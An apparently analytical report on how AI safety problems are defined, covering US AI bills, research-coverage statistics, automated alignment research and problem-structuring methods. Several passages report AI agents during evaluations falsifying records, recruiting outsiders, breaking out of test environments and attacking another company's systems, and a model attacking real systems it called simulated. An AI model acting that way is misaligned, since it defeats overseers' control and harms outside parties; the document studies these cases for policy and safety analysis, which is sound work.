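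| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who examines models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Public release | No binding federal safety standards | Needs approval first | Needs tests against government standards first |
| Internal use | In the July version, companies report its risks and an emergency order can stop it | Approval depends on release | Needs tests first |

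Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would in effect turn the administration's existing practice into law. Its approval requirement would therefore repeat the July omission, unless the government used its power to block dangerous models before anyone applied to release one.

The FRONTIER Act is the weakest of the three on standards but covers more than releases. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version requires developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Large developers must also report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the very largest must hire an independent organisation that can see their records at any time. If a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary can suspend its development, deployment or internal use. A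 company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

This approach avoids having to define when internal use begins, but it depends on somebody recognising an imminent catastrophe. OpenAI's staff did not recognise one when they found the first message board.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would require tests before internal deployment. The draft would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of development. Companies would be liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. The bill's sponsors had published an outline in November, and in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments".

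Even a rule about internal deployment could apply too late. OpenAI's agents left their first note during a training run and attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a company could reasonably argue that neither counts as deployment. A duty to test before deployment would require more evaluations like the one in which the attack happened. The draft's provisions on oversight and liability fit the case better because they don't depend on deployment in the same way.

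A duty to contain models during training and testing would address the problem more directly. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after the incident, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such a duty to the act.

Another weakness of the SAFE draft is how late most of it would take effect. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

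### Fifty deaths in a single incident

The FRONTIER Act's threshold also excludes many harms. The July version defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

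Suppose a chatbot's bad advice contributes to 60 deaths in 60 households. The total is above the threshold, but no single incident involves more than one death, and bad advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct. A developer could find this pattern in its records and correctly report that it had found no catastrophic risk.

FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal proposal, the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026, left out the words "single incident", although state laws included them. The July bill put them back. The words make the duty easier to apply, because a company can compare the deaths from one incident with the threshold. To count deaths across incidents, it would also need a time period and a rule about which deaths to include.

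The bill's list of incidents that developers must report is broader. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the list's four entries require no actual harm. One of these, which the June draft omitted, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Such deception counts only "outside a designed evaluation", presumably so that companies need not report every test meant to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they began to falsify records, but the entry for loss of control would probably cover them anyway.

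### Whose harm counts

Critics of these lists object to the thresholds, but they also argue that a field preoccupied with extreme risk neglects people whom AI already harms, who often have little power to complain. When the June draft appeared, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said it did nothing about algorithmic discrimination, consumer fraud, young people's mental health, AI companions or deepfakes, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that the draft also left out most of the organisations that use AI. Discrimination often happens when these organisations use it.

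The best argument on this side is that such harms are certain and that someone could reduce them now. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to choose which claims to check, and the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded money back, which drove many families into debt. Harsh laws and officials caused much of the damage, but the model's scores affected which families were harmed.

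None of the five lists would have led anyone to examine that model, because it was far too simple to count as a frontier model, it had no dangerous abilities, and it harmed families one at a time.

The definition can leave out harm to workers in the same way, even in safety work. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. A test of the filter would measure how much toxic text it caught, but not how the work had affected the labellers.

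Those who want a narrow remit reply that a catastrophe cannot be put right afterwards, whereas a court or regulator can at least compensate someone who was wrongly refused a benefit. Tests for biological weapons also need rare specialists with security clearance. If an institute moves them to work on fraud or bias, few other organisations can take over the testing, while most democracies already have bodies that deal with discrimination. The Dutch case partly supports this argument, because the data protection authority did fine the tax authority, but only in December 2021, eight years after the model came into use.

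A scope built around people whom AI systems affect in daily life also misses some risks. It would probably have missed OpenAI's research model, which had no customers, ranked no job applicants and decided no benefit claims. An auditor looking for unfair treatment would have found nobody affected until the agents broke into another company.

Part of the disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill 10 million people. If its chance is 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, and a small team of specialists is clearly worth protecting. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is one death a year, and the same team might do more good elsewhere. No test can show which probability is right, so both sides can calculate correctly and still disagree.

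Focusing on extreme risks doesn't guarantee good work on them, although it is plausible that covering more kinds of risk would weaken that work. OpenAI had tracked cyber abilities since 2023, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test of those abilities. OpenAI could have assessed the agents' conduct and monitored them without also covering discrimination or labour.

The two camps have also cooperated. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter to the Senate. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which are best known for their work on extreme risk, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. They asked for binding government standards and more examination of models before internal and external deployment. They listed further protections for children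 who use chatbots among the measures that deserved attention but were not part of the minimum they asked for.

They also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. This may matter more to the dispute than the wording of any definition, because a narrow federal definition does much less damage if other authorities can cover the harms it omits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though it would have preserved laws on how people use AI and laws that protect minors. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

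## Why narrow definitions are chosen and when they are right

People can leave a harm out of a problem definition without deciding to. They often start with a broad goal, find that they can't measure it or act on it, and replace it step by step with something they can.

### How a broad goal shrinks

Passi and Barocas followed one such project in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019). One of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US company and observed the company's work for a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. It wanted to improve the quality of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

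The staff disagreed about what quality meant, but they agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business. They decided to define quality as whether a given dealer would finance the person, so the task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, because they gained little from it. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly affect approval. CarCorp could not legally obtain exact scores without consent, and it had approximate ranges for only about 10% of its leads. The analysts then pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, and the task became predicting who scored above 500. Many people were in a range from 476 to 525, which includes scores above and below that cutoff, and the best model did only slightly better than a coin flip. The company halted the project two months later.

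Each step was reasonable, but the move from the first question to the last changed who could reach a dealer. Under matching, nearly everyone had some chance. Under the threshold, someone with a score of 480 would reach none, even if dealers had lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have learned from the dealers' past decisions and repeated their prejudices. The staff did not explicitly debate either effect. By the time the project failed, the narrow question had replaced the original one, and an analyst blamed the difficulty of telling low scores apart without mentioning the difficulty of defining a good lead.

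This was one commercial project unrelated to AI safety, but safety teams also have to work with the data they can get. A team that wants to know how a chatbot affects people over a year may have only transcripts of single conversations.

### Benchmarks, specialists, teams and budgets

Benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score, also encourage narrow definitions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. Capabilities research is mostly crisp because a developer can train a model, score it, adjust the training and repeat. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model is aligned by releasing it and watching for harm, so alignment researchers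 measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and then have to judge how well these indicate alignment. A researcher who needs a publishable result this year has a reason to improve the score and leave that judgement to someone else.

Professional training also affects which problems people see. *AI Thinking* (Newman-Griffis, 2024) describes how AI experts learn to formulate a problem by matching an application to a known type of task with established methods. If people depend on a chatbot for company, such an expert might build a classifier that detects distress, while a psychologist might ask what the chatbot has replaced in their lives. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports a similar split in research papers, with terms about catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks appearing only in the AI safety literature and work on labour and the environment much more prominent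 in AI ethics.

Organisations then build these habits into teams. Starbuck (1983) argued in *Organizations as Action Generators* that organisations usually keep doing what they already do and describe problems in a way that justifies it. They seldom start with a problem and then look for an action. Once an activity has its own specialists, budget and floor space, it continues automatically.

Starbuck's main example is Facit, a Swedish company that made mechanical calculators better and more cheaply than anyone else. By 1970 it employed 14,000 people. A subsidiary had designed electronic calculators, but top managers declined to produce them. They relied on the company's usual sources of information and concluded that their customers would switch to electronics slowly. Facit had no way to gather information from people who were already buying electronic calculators. When demand collapsed,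 the managers closed typewriter and furniture factories to save the calculator factories, although sales staff were turning away orders for typewriters and furniture. New owners replaced the managers, and the company recovered in less than a year.

An AI company with a large red team and a library of harmful prompts could make the same mistake by treating every new danger as a reason to write more prompts. The team that owns a filter can improve it, but there may be no team responsible for failures in how the filter interacts with the product's memory. However, Starbuck drew on organisations in crisis, so the case doesn't show how often such routines work well. Facit's routines had more than doubled its sales and profits in the eight years before the collapse.

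Companies also have a financial reason to prefer some problems. Reducing how often a model invents facts improves the product, while studying how customers' agents interfere with one another may only produce bad news. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six US universities. It found that corporate research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and that attention to problems after release, such as bias, had declined. This fits the financial explanation but doesn't prove it, because developers also know most about the stage they control.

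### Where the research goes

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the newest detailed count of AI safety papers. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,182 papers as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model (761 papers); red-teaming (422); and training methods for alignment (398). Only 19 (0.9%) are mainly about multi-agent safety. About 94% rely on automated metrics, while 1.1% study people, 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audit a system. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva found no safety paper whose abstract names Black communities, and argues that the field's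 scope depends on whose harm is at stake.

Some of this follows from Silva's definitions. Silva deliberately used the narrow sense of safety found in company frameworks and counted most work on social bias as ethics, so few of the papers classed as safety were likely to address harm to people. The result about race is more robust, because Silva also checked the vocabulary of each abstract independently of its category. Another count shows how much the definition matters. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that researchers overlook deskilling and addiction, found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025 alone, while Silva counted 1,282 at a largely overlapping set of conferences.

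The classification is fairly reliable for broad categories. A second model's decisions matched 98% of those about which papers to keep at the first stage, but only 85% of those about whether safety was a real aim of the paper. The figure of 19 is less certain because each paper could be assigned only one main topic. The count also omits preprints, company reports and everything from 2026, including most of the experiments on agent teams described earlier.

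*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, updated to March 2026) is an MIT database of 1,725 risks extracted from 74 published frameworks and sorted into 24 categories. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 categories, and none covers more than 20. Only 7% of the frameworks include multi-agent risks. The repository itself didn't add that category until April 2025, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026).

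In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the same group, the MIT AI Risk Repository, used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the US government, for the risks they address. Multi-agent risks were among the five least covered categories. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues from the group searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of each risk.

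| What researchers counted | Total | Share that covers multi-agent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, by main topic (Silva) | 2,182 | 0.9% |
| Published risk frameworks (Slattery and colleagues) | 74 | 7% |
| Largest listed companies (Saeri and colleagues) | 100 | 1% |

These figures measure different things, and each has its own bias. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, so specialised work on groups of agents may be missing. Saeri and colleagues could see only what companies disclose, and their sample leaves out developers that are not publicly listed. Many of the 100 companies may also have had no groups of agents to worry about when the researchers collected the documents, mostly in early 2026.

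A small share doesn't by itself prove neglect, because some risks deserve little attention. To test for neglect, Saeri and colleagues compared the risks companies acknowledged with 272 experts' judgements of how severe each risk was, and found no clear relationship (a rank correlation of −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28). Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers among the 100 companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. Expert opinion is an imperfect standard, but severity doesn't appear to explain which risks companies mention, and familiarity may explain more.

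### Automated researchers and measurable problems

AI now does some safety research itself. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested how well it does this when the problem is already well defined. They chose ten failures with public benchmarks: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

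For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agent used the scores to plan its next attempt. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

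Share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that achieved 90%, 30% and 0% on three benchmarks would average 40% but score 0. This kept agents from concentrating on the easiest test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

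The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They helped with almost every failure in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise, so even a narrow problem needs several different measures.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. Still, the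 study shows that once people have defined a failure and built good tests for it, AI can do much of the remaining work cheaply.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

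All ten failures concern the behaviour of one model, not a team of agents, a company's supervision or a weakened institution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated researchers have nothing to improve against when a failure has no benchmark. They also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment slow. Testing agent teams is expensive for similar reasons. Automation therefore lowers the cost of solving measurable problems much more than the cost of solving others, and more of the budget may go to measurable problems as a result.

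Bowkis and colleagues describe a more serious danger, which arises if developers use AI not only to produce fixes but also to judge whether the next model is safe overall. As with the laboratory hazards discussed earlier, extra checks add little if they all miss the same things. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots in their research, and training on human approval leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice. The overall safety judgement could therefore be badly overconfident even if every individual result were correct.

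But researchers can make more problems measurable. Until they built the hospital task described earlier, nobody could score how well a team of agents protected sepsis patients. The task gives a percentage that an automated researcher could try to raise. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks while AI searches for methods. They also propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. Automation could widen the field if the people whose time it frees choose or build new benchmarks, but it will narrow the field if they keep refining existing ones.

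### What a narrow definition makes possible

The automated-researcher study is also good evidence for narrow definitions. The agents made progress because "caving to a user's stated belief" is specific enough to test hundreds of times, while "harm to society" is not. Passi and Barocas documented how much a project can lose when a broad goal is translated into a specific problem, but they still regard such translations as unavoidable, and as useful because they give people something they can act on.

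Narrow definitions also make it easier to hold someone to account. If a developer promises that its agent will never delete a file without permission, one unauthorized deletion breaks the promise, whereas a developer that promises to benefit society can explain away almost any result. The experiments on agent teams give this argument some support, since naming one safety lead worked better than telling every agent it was responsible. However, the lead was responsible for the whole program, so clear accountability doesn't always require a narrow scope.

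Narrow definitions also let people specialise. A person who understands viruses well enough to test a model for biological risks may know nothing about credit scoring, but a field can cover both. This succeeds only if somebody works on the remaining problems. The low counts for multi-agent risk suggest that this doesn't happen automatically, particularly for failures that arise between specialities.

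The best-known narrow definition of alignment is intent alignment, which Christiano (2018) set out in *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. A system is aligned in this sense if it is trying to do what its operator wants, whatever its knowledge or ability. Christiano compared an aligned system to a human assistant who tries hard to help but may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Learning more would make the assistant better at the job, but not more aligned. The definition also leaves out the problem of working out what is right, because an aligned system would try to do that itself and ask the operator when a decision was important enough.

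This definition is useful because it separates problems with different remedies. Suppose one assistant books a flight to Portland, Maine, for someone who wanted Portland, Oregon, while another steers its user towards an airline that pays it a commission. More knowledge would correct the first assistant's mistake but make the second better at cheating its user. General progress in AI might therefore fix many mistakes but make bad motives more dangerous, which is a good reason to study motives separately.

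It is not always clear whether a model made an honest mistake or engaged in motivated reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems that it described as simulated, it could have been honestly mistaken, or it could have believed they were simulated because that belief allowed it to finish the task. Someone who studies only motives would have to determine which explanation was true before knowing whether the case was in scope.

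### When parts can be studied apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave a more general answer to when a narrow scope is safe. He called a system nearly decomposable if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period it depends on them only through some total or average.

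Simon's example was heat in a building. Suppose one office is 10 degrees warmer than the next, and the wall between them lets the gap shrink by 1% an hour. After t hours the gap is

10 × 0.99^t degrees

After one hour it is 9.9 degrees, so someone deciding whether to take off a sweater can ignore the neighbouring office. After a week with the same wall, it is about 1.8 degrees, and an engineer who planned the heating for one office alone would be badly wrong.

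This suggests a test for a problem definition. Researchers should state how long safety has to last, list the ways the part they are studying and other parts can affect each other, and estimate how large those effects could be in that time. If they would be very small, researchers can study the part alone. Otherwise they have to study a larger unit or cut the connections that allow the effects.

A law firm's use of a model to summarise contracts would pass the test if each run received one contract and had no tools or memory, and a lawyer compared the summary with the contract the same day. The relevant failure would be a claim that the contract doesn't support. The ExploitGym runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face fail the test.

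| | Contract summaries | ExploitGym runs, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How long safety has to last | Until the lawyer's check that day | Several days of evaluation |
| Links between runs | None | A shared server and shared logins |
| What can cross in that time | Almost nothing | Over 70,000 messages and files |
| What to study | One summary at a time | The whole group, unless the link is cut |

The law firm's definition is adequate only for that period. If its lawyers gradually stop reading contracts because the model's summaries are usually right, over five years the model weakens the check meant to catch its mistakes. Someone who cares about the firm's competence in five years needs a wider definition, even though the software is the same.

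Simon's point about totals can save work when a link is strong. In the earlier example of public comments, the number of comments affects the agency, whoever sends them. A tester could therefore study one comment-writing assistant alongside an estimate of the total number of comments, without simulating every citizen.

Passing the test means only that a part can be studied alone, not that the part is safe. Anthropic's agents, for example, attacked outside systems even though their runs were separate. The test also depends on knowing the links, and OpenAI had provided its server for downloading software, not for conversation. Researchers can look for unknown links by running some agents in strict isolation and others in the normal setting, then comparing the results. A clear difference would show that something in the normal setting matters, even if no one yet knows what it is.

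### Is product safety the wrong problem?

Some people who worry mainly about extinction or a permanent loss of control think much of the AI safety field is improving today's products while believing that it is preventing a catastrophe. Other critics have the opposite complaint, that the field is too preoccupied with catastrophe.

Both sides can cite Silva's data. Few safety papers mention harm to people, and only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That figure understates the work relevant to extreme risk, because interpretability and alignment training could also help with it, though the two sides dispute whether they do.

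One argument for the complaint is that present models are too weak to stand in for a superintelligent one. If a researcher invents a situation in which a model has a reason to deceive, and the model does so, this may show only that it can reason through the scenario. The objection is reasonable for contrived tests, but the events of 2026 have weakened it by showing that present models can already do some of what researchers feared from future ones. OpenAI's agents recruited volunteers, falsified records and attacked another company, although nobody had written a scenario in which they were supposed to.

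A second argument is that companies already have to make their products safe enough to sell, so charities that pay for the same work may add little. This argument is strong where customers notice the harm. But customers liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and they would not have seen that OpenAI's internal evaluations lacked monitors. Commercial incentives therefore leave some gaps even in the safety of present systems, and charities could fund work on those.

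Another part of the complaint is that safer products sell better, and that the revenue pays for more powerful models. This is plausible, and it could make useful safety work harmful on balance. But the size of the effect is very uncertain, because people also buy products with serious safety problems.

Simon's idea also applies to the remaining question of whether solutions for present models will work on later ones. If developers use each generation of AI to help check the next, as in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, today's models are strongly linked to future ones by design, and a hidden flaw in one generation could affect the assessment of its successor. A fix may not carry over as easily as a flaw. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that, with a sufficiently powerful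 model, developers may not get a second chance to correct an overoptimistic assessment.

A funder concerned with extreme risk could therefore ask whether a result would still hold for a more capable model that was trying to avoid detection. Training that makes a chatbot less flattering may well not meet that standard. A monitor that blocks an agent's attack without relying on the agent's stated reasons has a better chance, and companies would also want it for their products.

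## Problem-structuring methods and how they work

Simon's test helps researchers check a boundary once they have decided what to study, but it is less useful when people disagree about what the problem is. A problem-structuring method is a procedure a group uses to compare several definitions of a problem before trying to solve it. Many of these methods come from operational research, a field that uses mathematical models to help organisations make decisions.

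In an invented example, a school wants to give its pupils an AI tutor, a chatbot that helps with homework, and has to decide what would make it safe. The head teacher worries about offensive answers. Teachers worry that pupils will stop thinking for themselves, parents want to know who can read the conversations, and pupils fear that teachers will search them for evidence of cheating.

### Wicked problems and messes

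*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) distinguishes "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. A chess problem is tame because everyone agrees on what counts as a solution and can tell when they have found it. Social policy problems are wicked, in the sense of tricky, because nobody can describe them definitively and people disagree about what would be fair or good for the public. For example, people variously blame street crime on too few police, too many police, inadequate laws, a lack of opportunity or guns. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, so choosing an explanation settles much of the answer. Mistakes can also be hard to reverse, since a city can't build a motorway just to see whether it works.

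The tutor is a wicked problem with some tame parts. The school should send it 1,000 typical questions and count the offensive answers, but that wouldn't be enough to establish whether the tutor is safe.

Russell Ackoff, an American operational researcher, emphasised that problems also affect each other. If the school's filter is too strict, for example, pupils may switch to an unfiltered chatbot at home, where nobody at the school can help them. Ackoff called such sets of interacting problems "messes". A memorial article from INFORMS (2009), a professional society for operational research, quotes a 1972 speech in which he complained that "messes were murdered by reducing them to problems", and problems by reducing them to models. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* accepts the point, and asks why operational researchers keep putting models into large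 systems when they know that events outside a model's scope will disturb its effects.

### Soft systems methodology

*Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland, 2000) describes how researchers at Lancaster University developed soft systems methodology after an engineering approach failed. They had planned to name a system's objective and then design the system to achieve it. This approach suits a request to raise a chemical plant's output, but most of the managers they worked with found it hard to say what the system was or what it was for. The European Common Agricultural Policy, for example, was meant to raise productivity, protect farm jobs and serve consumers well. These objectives were equally important, and progress on any one set back the others.

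A director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked the group how to improve the project to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Checkland and a colleague treated it as an engineering project and did not think of defining it any other way. But Britain was trying to join the European Common Market, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, had made Concorde a test of Britain's sincerity. Checkland later thought that defining it as a political project might have been at least as useful.

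Soft systems methodology makes people write down such alternatives. They begin by talking to those involved and drawing a "rich picture", a sketch of the people, their concerns and their conflicts. They then write several root definitions, each of which describes a purposeful activity from one point of view. The head teacher's might be "a system to keep offensive answers away from pupils", and a teacher's might be "a system to help pupils learn to work without the tutor". The letters CATWOE provide a check that each definition is complete. For the teacher's definition, the answers might be:

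- **C**ustomers, whom the activity benefits or harms: the pupils.
- **A**ctors, who carry it out: pupils and teachers.
- **T**ransformation, what changes into what: pupils who need help become pupils who don't.
- **W**orldview, the belief that makes this worth doing: homework is for learning, not for producing correct answers.
- **O**wner, who could stop it: the school's governors.
- **E**nvironment, the constraints that people take as given: the budget and the exam rules.

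The group then models the activities that each definition would logically require. The teacher's definition requires someone to set exercises, have pupils try them first, give hints, and regularly test pupils without the tutor. Comparing this model with what happens at the school might reveal that nobody tests pupils without the tutor, so the school can't tell whether they are becoming dependent on it.

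The group debates such differences and looks for changes that are desirable and feasible. According to BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods, the group also seeks "accommodations between conflicting interests", meaning arrangements that people can accept even though they still disagree.

The method is good at exposing a purpose that everyone has taken for granted. A group could use it before STPA to argue about which losses belong on the list. But it can't supply a point of view that nobody in the group has thought of, and six engineers may well write definitions that all reflect an engineering point of view. Constraints also stay in the Environment category unless somebody questions them. The school might put the supplier's ownership of the conversations there, although it could negotiate a different contract.

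### SODA: merging maps of causes

Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA) starts with individual interviews. The analyst maps each person's account as short statements joined by arrows from causes to effects or from means to ends, then merges the maps and takes the result to a workshop. Rouwette and Franco, in *Engaged Decision Making*, describe a version in which participants gather the issues as a group. They then cluster and link the issues, rate the most central ones, agree on goals, look for loops and possible solutions, and choose actions. The product is a shared map and a list of priorities.

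Suppose a teacher says that using the AI tutor more makes pupils practise less, which weakens their skills. A pupil says that when homework feels too hard, they use the tutor more. Neither account contains a loop, but when the analyst merges them, more use leads to less practice, weaker skills, harder homework and still more use. Pupils could therefore become more dependent on the tutor even if all its answers were correct and polite, and a definition of safety based on single answers would leave this out.

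SODA is therefore useful when several people each know part of how a failure happens. But a map records what people believe, so it will include a link that everyone wrongly believes in and omit a cause that nobody has noticed. It also doesn't show how strong the loop is, so the school would still have to measure that. Merging maps requires judgement too. The analyst joined the teacher's "weak skills" to the pupil's "homework feels too hard" on the assumption that one leads to the other, but the teacher may simply set too much homework.

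### Strategic choice: linked decisions and three kinds of uncertainty

John Friend and Allen Hickling developed the strategic choice approach for planners whose decisions depend on one another. The planners list the decisions they face, mark those that are linked, and write down the options for each. They then rule out incompatible combinations of options and compare the rest.

The school might face three decisions: whether to admit all pupils or only those over 14, whether to keep or delete conversations, and whether teachers should review conversations that the software flags. With two options each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Teachers can't review deleted conversations, and the governors won't admit younger pupils without a review. Only four combinations satisfy both conditions:

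| Pupils admitted | Conversations | Teacher review |
|---|---|---|
| All | Kept | Yes |
| Over 14 | Kept | Yes |
| Over 14 | Kept | No |
| Over 14 | Deleted | No |

If one committee decides to admit everyone and another promises parents that it will delete the conversations, no combination satisfies both. A group that treated age and privacy as separate problems might not discover this until both decisions were public.

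The group also sorts its doubts into three kinds, because each needs a different response. Doubts about facts, such as how often the tutor gives offensive answers, need research. Doubts about values, such as how much privacy to give up for supervision, need guidance from the people entitled to decide. Doubts about related decisions, such as whether the government will restrict AI tutors, need a conversation with whoever will make those decisions. The group ends with a plan for what to decide now, what to investigate and what to postpone.

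This approach can reveal when a team keeps collecting data to answer a question about values, or treats a decision as its own when it depends on someone else's. But it only covers the decisions people list, so if nobody lists whether pupils need an AI tutor at all, every combination will include one.

### Strategic assumption surfacing and testing

Ian Mitroff, who had helped define the Type III error as a probability, developed this method with Richard Mason. To create opposition, the organiser divides people into groups that differ as much as possible, so that each can develop its own position without having to compromise early.

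Each group takes a different plan, lists everyone who could affect it or be affected by it, and writes down what it assumes about each of them. The group then rates each assumption by how important it is to the plan and how certain it is. Suppose one group at the school wants pupils to use a filtered tutor at home, and another wants them to use it only in supervised lessons. The first group may assume that pupils will report a disturbing answer. That assumption is important because no adult will be watching, and uncertain because a pupil may be embarrassed by what they asked.

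The groups then present their lists and argue about the assumptions that are both important and uncertain. They try to agree on a revised set and a plan based on it. If they can't, they at least know what they need to find out. For example, the school could ask pupils anonymously whether they have ever reported anything like this.

The method works well against a definition that depends on a doubtful assumption, but badly if everyone wrongly considers that assumption certain, because the debate leaves out assumptions rated as certain. Before May 2026, for instance, OpenAI's staff might well have rated the assumption that their agents' runs were separate as important but certain. Dividing people into opposing groups helps only if at least one group doubts the assumption.

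### Ulrich's twelve questions

Werner Ulrich designed critical systems heuristics so that ordinary citizens as well as planners could challenge a plan's boundary judgements. The method has twelve questions in four groups. People answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be.

| Concerns | Who | What | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as an improvement? |
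| Control | Who decides? | Which resources do they control? | Which conditions for success are outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who counts as an expert? | What expertise do they contribute? | What is supposed to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | How can those people challenge the plan? | Whose worldview prevails? |

The school may treat the supplier's test results as the guarantee of success. A pupil might say that the guarantee ought to include a way to complain and get a reply. Any difference between these two views identifies a boundary judgement that somebody can dispute. The pupil doesn't need to understand the test to ask why passing it should be enough.

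Midgley explains in *The Systemic Intervention Approach* that Ulrich considered a boundary judgement rational only if the people involved and affected had agreed on it in dialogue. In Ulrich's view, if planners refuse to listen, citizens have a right to embarrass them into a discussion. His method is therefore useful for exposing problem definitions that leave out the people harmed or let those in charge choose their own measure of success.

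The questions are less helpful with technical failures. All twelve questions could have excellent answers even if a software fault showed one pupil's conversations to another. Midgley also points out that exploring boundaries isn't enough to work out what to do next, so he combines the questions with methods for designing a solution.

### What happens at the margin

Midgley uses the term boundary critique for the wider practice of exploring and justifying boundaries, and focuses particularly on how a narrow boundary survives when people keep objecting to it. Suppose one group draws a narrow boundary and another draws a wider one around it. The people and issues between the two boundaries are marginal, because they matter to the second group but not to the first. Conflict over them can settle into a stable pattern in which habits and language mark them as either "profane", meaning that people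 may disregard them, or "sacred", meaning that people must respect them. At the school, staff might start to call parents who ask about privacy "difficult" and put their question last on every agenda. Meetings would then keep ending before anyone discussed privacy, even though nobody had decided that it didn't matter.

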